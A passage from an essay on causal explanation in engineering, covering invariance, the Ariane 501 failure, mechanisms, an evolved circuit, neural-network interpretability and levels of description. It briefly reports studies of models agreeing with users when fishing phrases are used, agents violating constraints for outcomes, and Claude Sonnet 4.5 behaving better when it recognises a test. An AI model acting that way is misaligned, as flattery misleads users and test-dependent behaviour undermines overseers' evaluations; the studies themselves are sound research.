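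Woodward's answer to such cases is that a correct and complete set of equations will be modular, so if changing one equation disturbs another, the set has left something out. The shaft supports this answer. Once the analyst adds an equation in which peak torque depends on diameter, the equations give the right stress for the thicker shaft. Adding the chamber's shape as a variable might correct the carburettor's equations in the same way. But engineers can add what is missing only if they know what it is, and they may not find out until they have changed the system.

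Judea Pearl defends modularity by arguing that what-if questions would be ambiguous without it. If we ask what would have happened had a lever moved differently, for example, it would be unclear whether to suppose that everything before the movement was different too. Cartwright replies that any rule that always settles this would remove the ambiguity, and that people understand what-if questions about systems that nobody has shown to be modular.

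A related dispute concerns the causal Markov condition, a principle behind many methods for finding causes in data. Roughly, it holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can tell us anything more about it. Hausman and Woodward based their argument for this condition on the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. Replying to Cartwright's criticisms in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they conceded that their argument had gaps and reconstructed it. Cartwright maintained in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that their proof was invalid.

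Engineers don't need to settle whether every system is modular. Cartwright points out that people can predict the result of a change that acts by several routes if they know its effect through the intended route and its total effect through all the others. In a modular system, they may know that the second effect is zero, but any other known value would also do. A similar problem arises in medical trials, where taking a pill may help patients by making them feel cared for, as well as through the drug it contains. Researchers give the control group a dummy pill instead of looking for a way to deliver the drug without this effect. Both groups then feel cared for, so the difference between their results shows what the drug does.

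An engineer who knows that a thicker shaft will raise the peak torque by 21% can fit a stronger joint at the same time. If the engineer assumes that the torque will stay at 400 N·m and keeps the existing joint, it may break.

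## How far does a known dependence hold?

The engineer who kept the old joint had a correct formula for the stress in a shaft, but applied it with a torque that the new shaft would change. Most dependences engineers know have limits like this, and the formula alone rarely shows where those limits are.

Hooke's law, for example, gives the force of a coil spring as F = -kX, where X is how far the spring is stretched, k is its stiffness, and the minus sign means that the force opposes the stretch. If k is 200 newtons per metre, the spring pulls back with 10 N at a stretch of 5 cm and with 20 N at 10 cm. Suppose that stretching it beyond 15 cm permanently deforms the wire. At 25 cm the spring will then pull back with less than the 50 N that the formula predicts, and it will stay longer when released, so the old measurements will no longer hold even below 15 cm. If it is now 4 cm longer at rest,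 pulling its end to the old 5 cm mark stretches it by only 1 cm and takes 2 N instead of 10.

The range of invariance here is every stretch up to 15 cm, in surroundings that do not change the stiffness. Other generalisations hold much more widely. According to Hitchcock and Woodward, among generalisations that hold under at least some testing interventions, the more invariant one gives the deeper explanation.

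### Ways to be more invariant

A generalisation can become more accurate within the same range, as when careful measurement of the spring might show that k is 197, not 200. It can also cover a wider range, as a force curve measured out to 25 cm would. The two improvements often come together. Special relativity, for example, corrects Newton's laws slightly at low speeds and also holds at speeds where they fail badly.

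The range should have no gaps near the values that matter. With X in metres, consider this rival to Hooke's law:

F = -200X - 100,000 × X(X - 0.05)(X - 0.10)

The formula with the extra term gives the right force at 0, 5 and 10 cm, where that term is zero. At 7.5 cm it gives 10.3 N, but the real spring pulls with 15 N. Hitchcock and Woodward alter Galileo's law of falling bodies in the same way and compare the result to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day. They suggest that an explanatory generalisation must hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual ones. Tests at a few points can't establish this without some reason to expect smooth behaviour between them.

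A known dependence is also more useful if it holds however someone sets the variable. A weight of 20 N, lowered gently, stretches the spring by 10 cm. If someone hooks on the same weight and lets go, the spring stretches about 20 cm before bouncing back, far enough to damage the wire. Similarly, Hitchcock and Woodward's formula for a plant's height fails if the gardener pours on the whole season's water on the last day. Replacing the total amount of water with a separate variable for each week's water would give a formula that holds however the gardener spreads the water over the season.

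Finally, a generalisation can be extended to include a background condition, which is a factor it relied on but left out. Steel becomes less stiff as it warms. If this spring loses 0.05 N/m of stiffness per degree above 20 °C, a better formula is F = -(200 - 0.05(T - 20))X, where T is the spring's temperature in °C. At 220 °C and a stretch of 10 cm, this gives a force of 19 N instead of 20 N. The old formula was implicitly for a spring at room temperature.

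Hitchcock and Woodward call this last improvement "perhaps, the most fundamental". Explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, and only this improvement identifies more of the factors it depends on. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, on which Galileo's law itself depends, so they also explain why a fall that takes one second on Earth takes about 1.6 seconds on Mars.

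How far a dependence holds depends on whether it still holds when relevant conditions change. Holding under many different background conditions is not enough, because every true generalisation holds across changes in things that don't affect it, such as the price of tea. A formula that fails when relevant conditions change has left out a variable.

A deeper theory, with more variables, may be less accurate about the case at hand. A rough formula fitted to one plant can predict that plant's height better than a general theory of plant growth can. An engineer who will only use the spring indoors may reasonably prefer a careful measurement of its stiffness, k, to a theory of steel.

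Invariance also differs from what Hitchcock and Woodward call scope, the number of things a generalisation applies to. They imagine one neural circuit found in both snails and humans, and another found in a single species of snail. Rules about the first circuit apply to many more animals, but they need not hold under more changes to the circuit. A good track record is often evidence of scope. If a component has worked in a hundred identical machines, we have good reason to expect it to work in the next one, but much less reason if that machine is different.

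### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

Both rockets used an inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's orientation and speed from gyroscopes and accelerometers and sends them to the main computer. Ariane 5 carried two, one as a backup, with identical hardware and software. Part of the software aligned the system by finding the vertical and true north while the rocket stood still on the launch pad, and its results were meaningless after lift-off.

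On Ariane 4, engineers nonetheless let the alignment run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. The unit entered that mode 9 seconds before the end of the countdown. If the countdown then stopped, the launch team could resume it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well. As a result, the alignment on Ariane 5 ran for about 40 seconds into the flight.

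During that time it calculated the horizontal bias (BH), a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be greater than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so BH exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The unit's computer then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

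The engineers had considered this kind of error. They had found seven variables that might cause one, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they believed each had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

For Ariane 4, that was true of BH. Suppose, with invented figures, that BH never went above 8,000 on Ariane 4 and that it rises in proportion to horizontal velocity. The limit is then four times the highest value anyone would expect, which looks generous. On a rocket that gains horizontal velocity five times as fast, BH reaches 40,000 and exceeds the limit.

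The background condition was the trajectory. Everyone knew that Ariane 5 would fly a different one, but nobody had treated it as a variable that affected the unit's behaviour. The project partners had even agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. They would have exposed the fault by asking how large BH would become if the rocket followed that trajectory while the alignment was still running.

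Engineers could have tested the unit against Ariane 5's trajectory on the ground by feeding it simulated acceleration signals. Investigators did much the same after the crash and reproduced the failure. Before the flight, the supplier had rigorously tested the unit against environmental conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 would impose, but never against the new trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers used software models in place of the real units.

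It would also have helped to ask what would be lost if the alignment stopped at lift-off. On Ariane 5 nothing would have been lost, and stopping it would have removed the danger. The board's first recommendation was to switch the alignment off at that point.

The backup relied on a background condition too. A spare unit protects a rocket from a random hardware fault because two units are unlikely to develop the same fault at once. It does not protect the rocket from a design error that both units share.

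### Writing the limits down

Engineers often record a range of invariance as an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which a product should work. The spring's envelope might be a stretch of up to 12 cm, at -20 to 60 °C, with weights lowered gently. The 3 cm between that maximum and the point of damage is a safety margin, which allows for weak wire or a careless user. But a margin on stretch doesn't protect against rust if nobody thought to include rust in the envelope. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the unit's specification did not list the restrictions that followed from the unit's design, and said that such a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

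Programmers can record limits in the code. A precondition is something that must be true before a piece of code runs. The conversion's precondition is that BH lies between -32,768 and 32,767. An assertion is a statement that checks such a condition as the program runs.

Ariane 5's computer detected the error but wrongly responded by shutting down, so an assertion alone would not have saved the rocket. Capping the value at 32,767 would probably have kept the unit working, since nothing in flight needed BH. A written precondition would have been useful much earlier, if somebody had compared it with the new trajectory. The source code did not include the reason for leaving BH unprotected, and the volume of other documents hid it from outside reviewers. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it received, and check each one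 against the restrictions on the equipment.

### Narrow ranges in AI systems

An operating envelope is much harder to write for a large language model. Developers publish test scores, but a score is an average and doesn't show which small change to a question will produce a wrong answer.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for such changes in tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. They wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in each family differed in details such as names, clause order or picture layout, but kept the same task and difficulty. They ran each question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

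| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Some of this drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were scattered at random, its 95.6% accuracy would give it all 16 right answers only 49% of the time. It did better than that because its errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

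The more worrying result for an engineer is that when one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This resembles the doctored spring formula, which is right at several points and wrong between them. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same family, so passing three gives little reassurance about the fourth.

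A score can also depend on a setting that people forget to report. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, cut its 16-out-of-16 score on mathematical and procedural tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%. On vision tasks, the score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

These results don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each tried a question only once, and none tried the variants.

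### From one model version to the next

Developers replace models often, so the model version is a background condition of any finding about a model's behavior. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested whether people can get a model to agree by fishing for agreement. Parikh gave 45 models 20 choices with no clearly right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model answered a neutral version of each question and a version ending in "right?", as in "Luna is the better choice, right?"

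In the GPT series, adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 percentage points in early models but lowered it by 28 points in later ones. In the Claude series, the effect went from a 7-point increase to a 32-point decrease. Someone who had learned from an early model that "right?" encourages agreement would have been wrong about the direction of the effect in later models. By contrast, ending the question with "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45 models.

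Parikh used only one wording for each test, and newer models differ from older ones in size and training as well as age. The results show that the effect reversed, but not which change in the models reversed it.

Over shorter periods, the direction of an effect may be more stable than its size. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes experiments on sharing money. Models gave less to a partner after a report that the partner had been selfish, and this held across several snapshots of the models. But without any report, the rate of giving rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days. The model name stayed the same, so someone who relied on the first figure would have had no warning that it was out of date.

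Whether a new model version improves or damages a system can also depend on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With a prompt that asked for a grade directly, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a prompt that had the model check the passage against a list of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one factor depends on the value of another. A team that tested the new model with only one of these prompts would not have learned how the replacement affected agreement with the other.

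Safety results can change between versions too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five successors and rose in four.

Published research rarely keeps up with new language models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the newest model tested, 97% appeared after the successor's release. The findings may still be true of the models tested, but a team using a newer model has to check whether they apply to it.

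Parikh's tests suggest one way to do this. Each costs a few dollars or less per model, and anyone can repeat it at every release. Yu and colleagues likewise advise teams to check their prompts against human judgements whenever the model changes. A higher overall score isn't enough, because some newer models they tested scored better than their predecessors but misgraded some passages that the older ones had graded correctly.

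## Does understanding also require describing the mechanism?

A team that retests its prompts at every release learns whether a known dependence still holds, but not why it held or what might break it. Philosophers known as the new mechanists think that answering these questions requires describing the mechanism, meaning the parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. Stuart Glennan developed one version of this view in the 1990s, and Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published another in 2000.

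In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich use the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. Receptors turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels from sensory neurons through a network of other neurons to the motor neurons, and these make the muscles contract. "Tap the worm's head and it will reverse" is true and answers a what-if question, but it leaves out these steps. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) uses the term "global model" for a description that only links inputs to outputs, and reports that new mechanists judge such models unexplanatory, at least for the biological behaviour that interests them most.

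Craver's standard is even stricter. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse includes channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but not the molecular machinery that opens them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver calls the model a "mechanism sketch" that still needs filling in.

### Two questions about a balloon

Woodward objected that the mechanists' standard would exclude good explanations, including those that use the ideal gas law, which doesn't refer to molecules. The law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T (measured from absolute zero) to the amount of gas n and a constant R.

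Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that it depends on what needs explaining. Suppose Anna's balloon pops while she warms it with a hairdryer. Heating a gas from 20 °C to 50 °C at constant pressure increases its volume by about 10%, so the gas law helps explain why the balloon popped. But if Anna asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact more exactly. A better answer would mention the molecules, which move faster in a warmer gas and hit the walls harder.

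In the same way, the formula for the heated room explains why the room was at 15 °C on a cold night, but not why the room follows that formula. Siegel and Craver point out that several leading mechanists, including Craver and Glennan, accept Woodward's account of what makes a cause relevant. These mechanists want to explain how a system works as well as what brought an event about. The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to, though it remains open how much an engineer needs the explanation of how the system works.

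### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

A mechanism differs from a heap in that its parts are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose grains can change places without altering its mass, with a clock, whose parts can't be rearranged without affecting how it keeps time. But a clock also has parts that don't help it keep time, such as the decoration on its case, so mechanists need a way to tell which parts belong to the mechanism.

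Under Craver's 2007 criterion of mutual manipulability, a part's activity belongs to the mechanism if some intervention on it would change the behaviour of the whole, and some intervention on that behaviour would change the part's activity. To test both conditions, a biologist could silence one of the worm's touch neurons and see whether a tap still makes the worm reverse, then tap an intact worm and see whether the neuron fires.

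Neither half is enough alone. Getting people to start a mental task increases blood flow in the brain. But Craver, quoted in Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), excludes this increase from the mechanism because preventing it would not stop people from performing the task.

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the second half of the test requires an impossible experiment. To count as an intervention on the whole, a change must not affect the parts except through the whole. But the worm's reversing consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so anything that changes the reversing must also directly change at least one of those, and therefore isn't an intervention on the whole.

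Craver and colleagues responded by redescribing the whole as a process that leads from an input, such as the tap, to an output, such as the backward movement. Intervening on a tap is easy enough. For any candidate part, they propose three experiments:

- give the input while blocking the part, and see whether the output changes or disappears;
- stimulate the part directly, and see whether the output appears;
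- give the input, and see whether the part becomes active when the output appears.

The part's activity must also be of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, in all the experiments. If the experiments give the required results, the part lies causally between input and output. Craver and colleagues now think this is what it means for a part to belong to a mechanism.

Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary cause and effect, when Craver had set out to describe something different. They also object that a part can fail the new test and still belong to the mechanism, which matters more to an engineer. Craver and colleagues accept this second point and give the example of a person's two kidneys. Either can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may make no visible difference. An engineer who removes a component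 and sees no change may likewise have removed the backup, and may not discover this until the main component fails.

### How much detail?

In his 2007 book, Craver held that an ideal explanation describes everything relevant to the behaviour and nothing else. Many readers took this to mean that more detail always makes an explanation better, and several philosophers objected. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. For example, a crude model of particles hopping around a grid can reproduce the flow of real fluids. It helps explain why very different fluids flow alike, because it shows that most of their molecular differences don't matter. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel make a related point about gene networks, where the pattern of connections can explain the behaviour better if the structure of each component is left out.

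Craver denies having claimed that more detail is always better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. In a 2020 reply to critics, Craver and David Kaplan argued instead that more *relevant* detail is better. Levy and Bechtel could accept this, since they hold that the structure of the components is irrelevant to the behaviour they discuss. The remaining dispute is about which details are relevant, and that depends on what is being explained.

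Engineers face this choice whenever they explain a fault. Suppose one ring of an electric hob stays cold. Van Eck (2015), in *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science*, argues that the explanation should describe the fault in detail, including how the wiring has broken. It need only say what the other parts of the hob normally do, because that information is only there to locate the fault. Van Eck calls this combination "local specificity and global abstraction".

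Redesign can require a more detailed description of the mechanism. Van Eck describes an electric wok that heated its bowl unevenly because its heating elements sat in too narrow a channel. Nothing had broken, but the engineers wanted to change *how* the wok heated its bowl, so they needed structural details that would have been a distraction in explaining why a wok did not heat at all.

Van Eck's recommendation works best when the fault lies in a particular part. On Ariane 501, the reference unit shut down as its specification required, and its software had worked well on Ariane 4. An investigator who looked for a broken part to describe in detail, and summarised everything else by its normal function, could easily have missed that the software did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory.

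### Mechanisms as sets of finer dependences

Woodward agrees that mechanisms are worth knowing about. On the interventionist view, describing a mechanism means finding the factors between an input and an output, and how each depends on the one before. A mechanism on this view is a set of finer dependences, and it is valuable because knowing it lets us answer more what-if questions. For example, the two dependences behind the heated room's formula also let us work out what the room's temperature would be without a thermostat, which we could not do from the formula alone.

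In reply, mechanists can make a strong case that engineers need to know the finer dependences, because they can learn only from the mechanism where a measured dependence will stop holding and what an untried structural change will do.

The gas law shows the appeal of this argument. Someone who had measured gases only at everyday pressures would have no reason to expect the law to fail at high pressure, but someone who knew about molecules would, because the law treats them as taking up no space and not attracting one another. Molecules fill well under 1% of the volume of ordinary air. If a compressor squeezes the air into a space several hundred times smaller, they fill a substantial part of it, and the law becomes badly inaccurate.

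But measuring at high pressure would also reveal the failure, just as stretching a spring too far reveals its limit. Investigators reproduced the Ariane 501 failure by feeding the unit the new trajectory, and engineers could have run the same test before the flight without learning more about how the unit worked inside. Knowing the mechanism is valuable here because engineers can't run every possible test, and it helps them choose which ones to run.

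Knowing the mechanism also doesn't reveal every limit of a generalisation. Siegel and Craver report Woodward's suggestion that facts about the mechanism are simply conditions that must hold for a generalisation to be true. They agree, but add that there are many more such conditions than steps between input and output. For example, a propped-open door isn't part of the heating system, but it makes the room's formula fail.

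The mechanists' argument is more persuasive for structural changes. Before anyone has built the new system, there is nothing to measure, so engineers have to base predictions on dependences that will survive the change. Both sides can accept this, since an interventionist can describe the mechanism here as a set of answers to further what-if questions. It also suggests that engineers need to describe the mechanism only in enough detail to identify those dependences. For example, predicting the temperature of a room without a thermostat requires a figure for the heat lost through the windows, but not the physics of glass.

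### A circuit that no person designed

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex pointed out that human designers make their work manageable by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts affect one another. In the 1990s he let a computer design a circuit without those restrictions, and he describes the result in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

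The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It occupied a corner of a reconfigurable chip, where software could set the functions and connections of 100 cells using 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second. A single cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasted a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to distinguish lengths of time far longer than its cells' reaction times.

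The program began with 50 random bit strings. It loaded each into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the two tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining strings, mostly the higher scorers, and flipping a few bits at random. The output looked perfect after about 4,100 generations, and the full run of 5,000 took two to three weeks.

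To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used another program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant value and measured the circuit's performance. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. This resembles the experiments in which Craver and colleagues block a part, and it had a weakness they would recognise. Clamping any one of certain cells did too little harm for the program to detect, but the damage was obvious once it had clamped them all. Thompson had to check these cases by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

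Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. Clamping one of these still severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

The circuit's range of invariance was narrow. It had evolved at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and worked perfectly within that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C, the output for the higher tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts, and when the chip cooled to 23.5 °C, the output for the lower tone began jumping to 5 volts. Loading the same design into a different region of the chip cut its score by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored the score. The circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

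Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to work out the mechanism. They found that whenever the input was high, the circuit settled into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second and then showed no detectable activity. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended, so some trace of that length must have survived in the circuit while it appeared inactive. They guessed that an electric charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the chip, but could not confirm it. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

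They could explain most of what happened next. The trace left a slight difference in how one part of the circuit began to oscillate, and the other parts turned this into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the parts was critical. The apparently unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of those signals, and interfering with these cells had much the same effect as changing the delays in a simulation.

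Each trial during evolution had lasted only five seconds, so the circuit might conceivably have run well for months and then suddenly misbehaved. Thompson and Layzell used their partial account to judge this highly unlikely, because every high half-cycle of the input returned the logic to the same fixed state. They reached that conclusion without knowing what stored the length of the pulse.

Researchers learned the circuit's other limits by heating it and moving it, when nobody could say how it worked. A diagram of its logic would even have been misleading, because the logic is the same on every chip of that type. An engineer could safely keep using the circuit on its original chip, within a few degrees of 31 °C. But to predict whether it would work on a redesigned chip, they would need to know about the physical effect that Thompson and Layzell failed to identify.

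### Reverse-engineering neural networks

Neural networks also come from an automatic search, and researchers who study their internals disagree about what to look for. Many hoped to reverse-engineer a network completely, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they turned away from that goal. They recommend picking a concrete task, such as detecting or changing a behaviour, and judging any method by whether it helps with that task.

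The team had moved in this direction because of their own results. Earlier in 2025, they had tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal values fitted to labelled examples, did better on kinds of request missing from those examples.

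Nanda and colleagues also point to work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This answered an important what-if question while most of the network's workings remained unknown.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao and colleagues had recently trained small language models in which almost all the connections had a strength of zero, so that people could trace the rest. In one, they found the circuit that determines whether a list in a computer program needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers therefore expected a long list to dilute the signal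 and cause mistakes, and it did.

They estimate that, even where the method works, such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Ordinary testing could have exposed the same weakness with much less computation if someone had thought to try long lists.

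## At what level should a system with many layers be described?

Anyone who tests a system or traces its workings must first choose which variables to look at. In a computer, these might be the states of transistors, the instructions a program runs, or the program's functions. The level of description is how fine-grained these variables are. At a badly chosen level, even thousands of correct experimental results may be of little use. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how this can happen in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, where they applied the methods of brain research to a computer chip that engineers already understood.

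### Removing one transistor at a time

The chip was the MOS 6502, versions of which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulator to run real games. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from the simulated chip and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

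Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong alone, but Jonas and Kording describe it as "grossly misleading" to conclude that these are Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, and a transistor's importance to one game is a poor guide to its importance in others.

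The experiment used three games and produced correct answers to more than 10,000 what-if questions, but Jonas and Kording judged that it had brought them little closer to understanding how the processor works. They compared their results with a description that electrical engineering students learn, which doesn't mention transistors. In that description, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then, for example, uses its arithmetic unit to add the contents of two registers (small stores inside the chip).

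The experiment may have failed to produce understanding because it used the wrong variables, rather than because no number of interventions could produce it. Its variables were whether a transistor was present and whether a game started. The students' knowledge also consists largely of answers to what-if questions, but about different variables. For example, if a register had held 7 instead of 5, adding 2 would have given 9 instead of 7 in every game. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors could have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

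So the problem was mostly the choice of variables, and the experiment didn't help find better ones. A list of 10,000 results doesn't show which transistors together make up a register. Removing transistors in combination would be slow, because there are more than six million pairs and a register contains many more than two transistors. Jonas and Kording say that testing a proposed structure for the brain would be reasonably easy if scientists had a way to come up with the right one.

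### Proportionality and stability

Philosophers have proposed several criteria for choosing variables. Stephen Yablo's is proportionality, which requires a cause to include enough detail to account for its effect, but no more. In Yablo's example, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. "The target's being red caused the pecking" seems a better explanation than "the target's being scarlet caused the pecking".

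In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) counts both claims as true, because replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would have stopped the pecking. But the claim about scarlet omits that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality required, roughly, that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, showed that this was too weak. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan meets the requirement, since the pigeon pecks at one and not the other, but it leaves out how the pigeon responds to any other colour. Woodward accepted the objection and revised the definition to favour, among the explanations we can actually give, those that show more fully what the effect depends on.

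The difference matters to someone who wants to change the outcome. In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, a car crashes on a bend. One explanation is that it was going 50 mph and would not have crashed at 20. Another is that it was going faster than 30 mph and would not have crashed at 30 or less. Both are true, but a driver needs the second to know how much to slow down.

Franklin-Hall also worries that a demand for completeness will lead to explanations that are too general. Suppose the pigeon also pecks if someone tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. "A red target, or tickling, or stimulation caused the pecking" covers every case but gives very little information about what happened. Woodward replies that the causes are separate variables, because someone can tickle the pigeon without changing the target. A blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to colour but not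 to tickling, and an explanation that lumps the causes together can't represent this. A single warning light shared by all of a machine's faults has the same weakness, because a mechanic can't use it to work out which repair will help.

Woodward's other criterion is stability, which is how well a dependence holds when background conditions change. The claim that a particular transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong may fail for a different version of the game, while the claim that the add instruction adds two numbers holds whatever program the chip is running.

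### When lower-level details stop mattering

Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance explains how a higher-level description can leave out so much and still be adequate. For example, a chip might read any voltage above 2 volts on a wire as a 1 and any below 0.8 volts as a 0. The voltage affects the chip's arithmetic, because a drop from 3 volts to 0.3 turns a 1 into a 0. But as long as the wire carries a 1, the difference between 2.9 and 3.4 volts doesn't affect the arithmetic.

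Lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if they affect it, but changing them makes no further difference while the higher-level variables keep their values. Woodward requires this of every such change, not just some. In a digital circuit, for example, replacing any voltage that counts as a 1 with any other that counts as a 1 must leave the outcome the same.

Conditional irrelevance is always relative to a particular outcome. The exact voltage affects how much heat the chip gives off, so an engineer designing its cooling can't describe the wire as simply carrying a 0 or a 1. Woodward acknowledges that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. *Autonomy generalised* builds on his account and argues that a higher level can be partly independent of the one below, with some lower-level details mattering and others not. This independence can fail, as it did when Thompson's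 evolved circuit worked less well on a second chip with the same logic.

### Must an interventionist prefer the lowest level?

Woodward and Hitchcock had connected the depth of an explanation with the range of what-if questions it lets us answer. Franklin-Hall and the philosopher Brad Weslake object that interventionists would then always have to treat explanations in biology, psychology or computer science as inferior substitutes for physical ones. A complete physical description of a processor, for example, would let us answer every question that a description of its instructions does, and many more. Franklin-Hall argues that adding proportionality doesn't solve the problem, because on one interpretation it favours no level, and on another it favours explanations so general that they are almost empty.

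Woodward answers that an explanation has to show what an outcome depends on, and that being able to derive the outcome in principle isn't enough. In the mid-1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on. It is hard to see what they won the prize for if Feynman already had the explanation because his theory implied that superconductivity occurs.

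Woodward adds that where conditional irrelevance holds, the higher-level explanation is *no worse* than the lower-level one, even if we could produce both. This claim is more modest than the one Franklin-Hall was looking for, because it doesn't show that a being with unlimited powers of calculation would ever have reason to prefer the higher level. But an engineer has good enough reason to choose the higher-level description if it is no worse and short enough to use.

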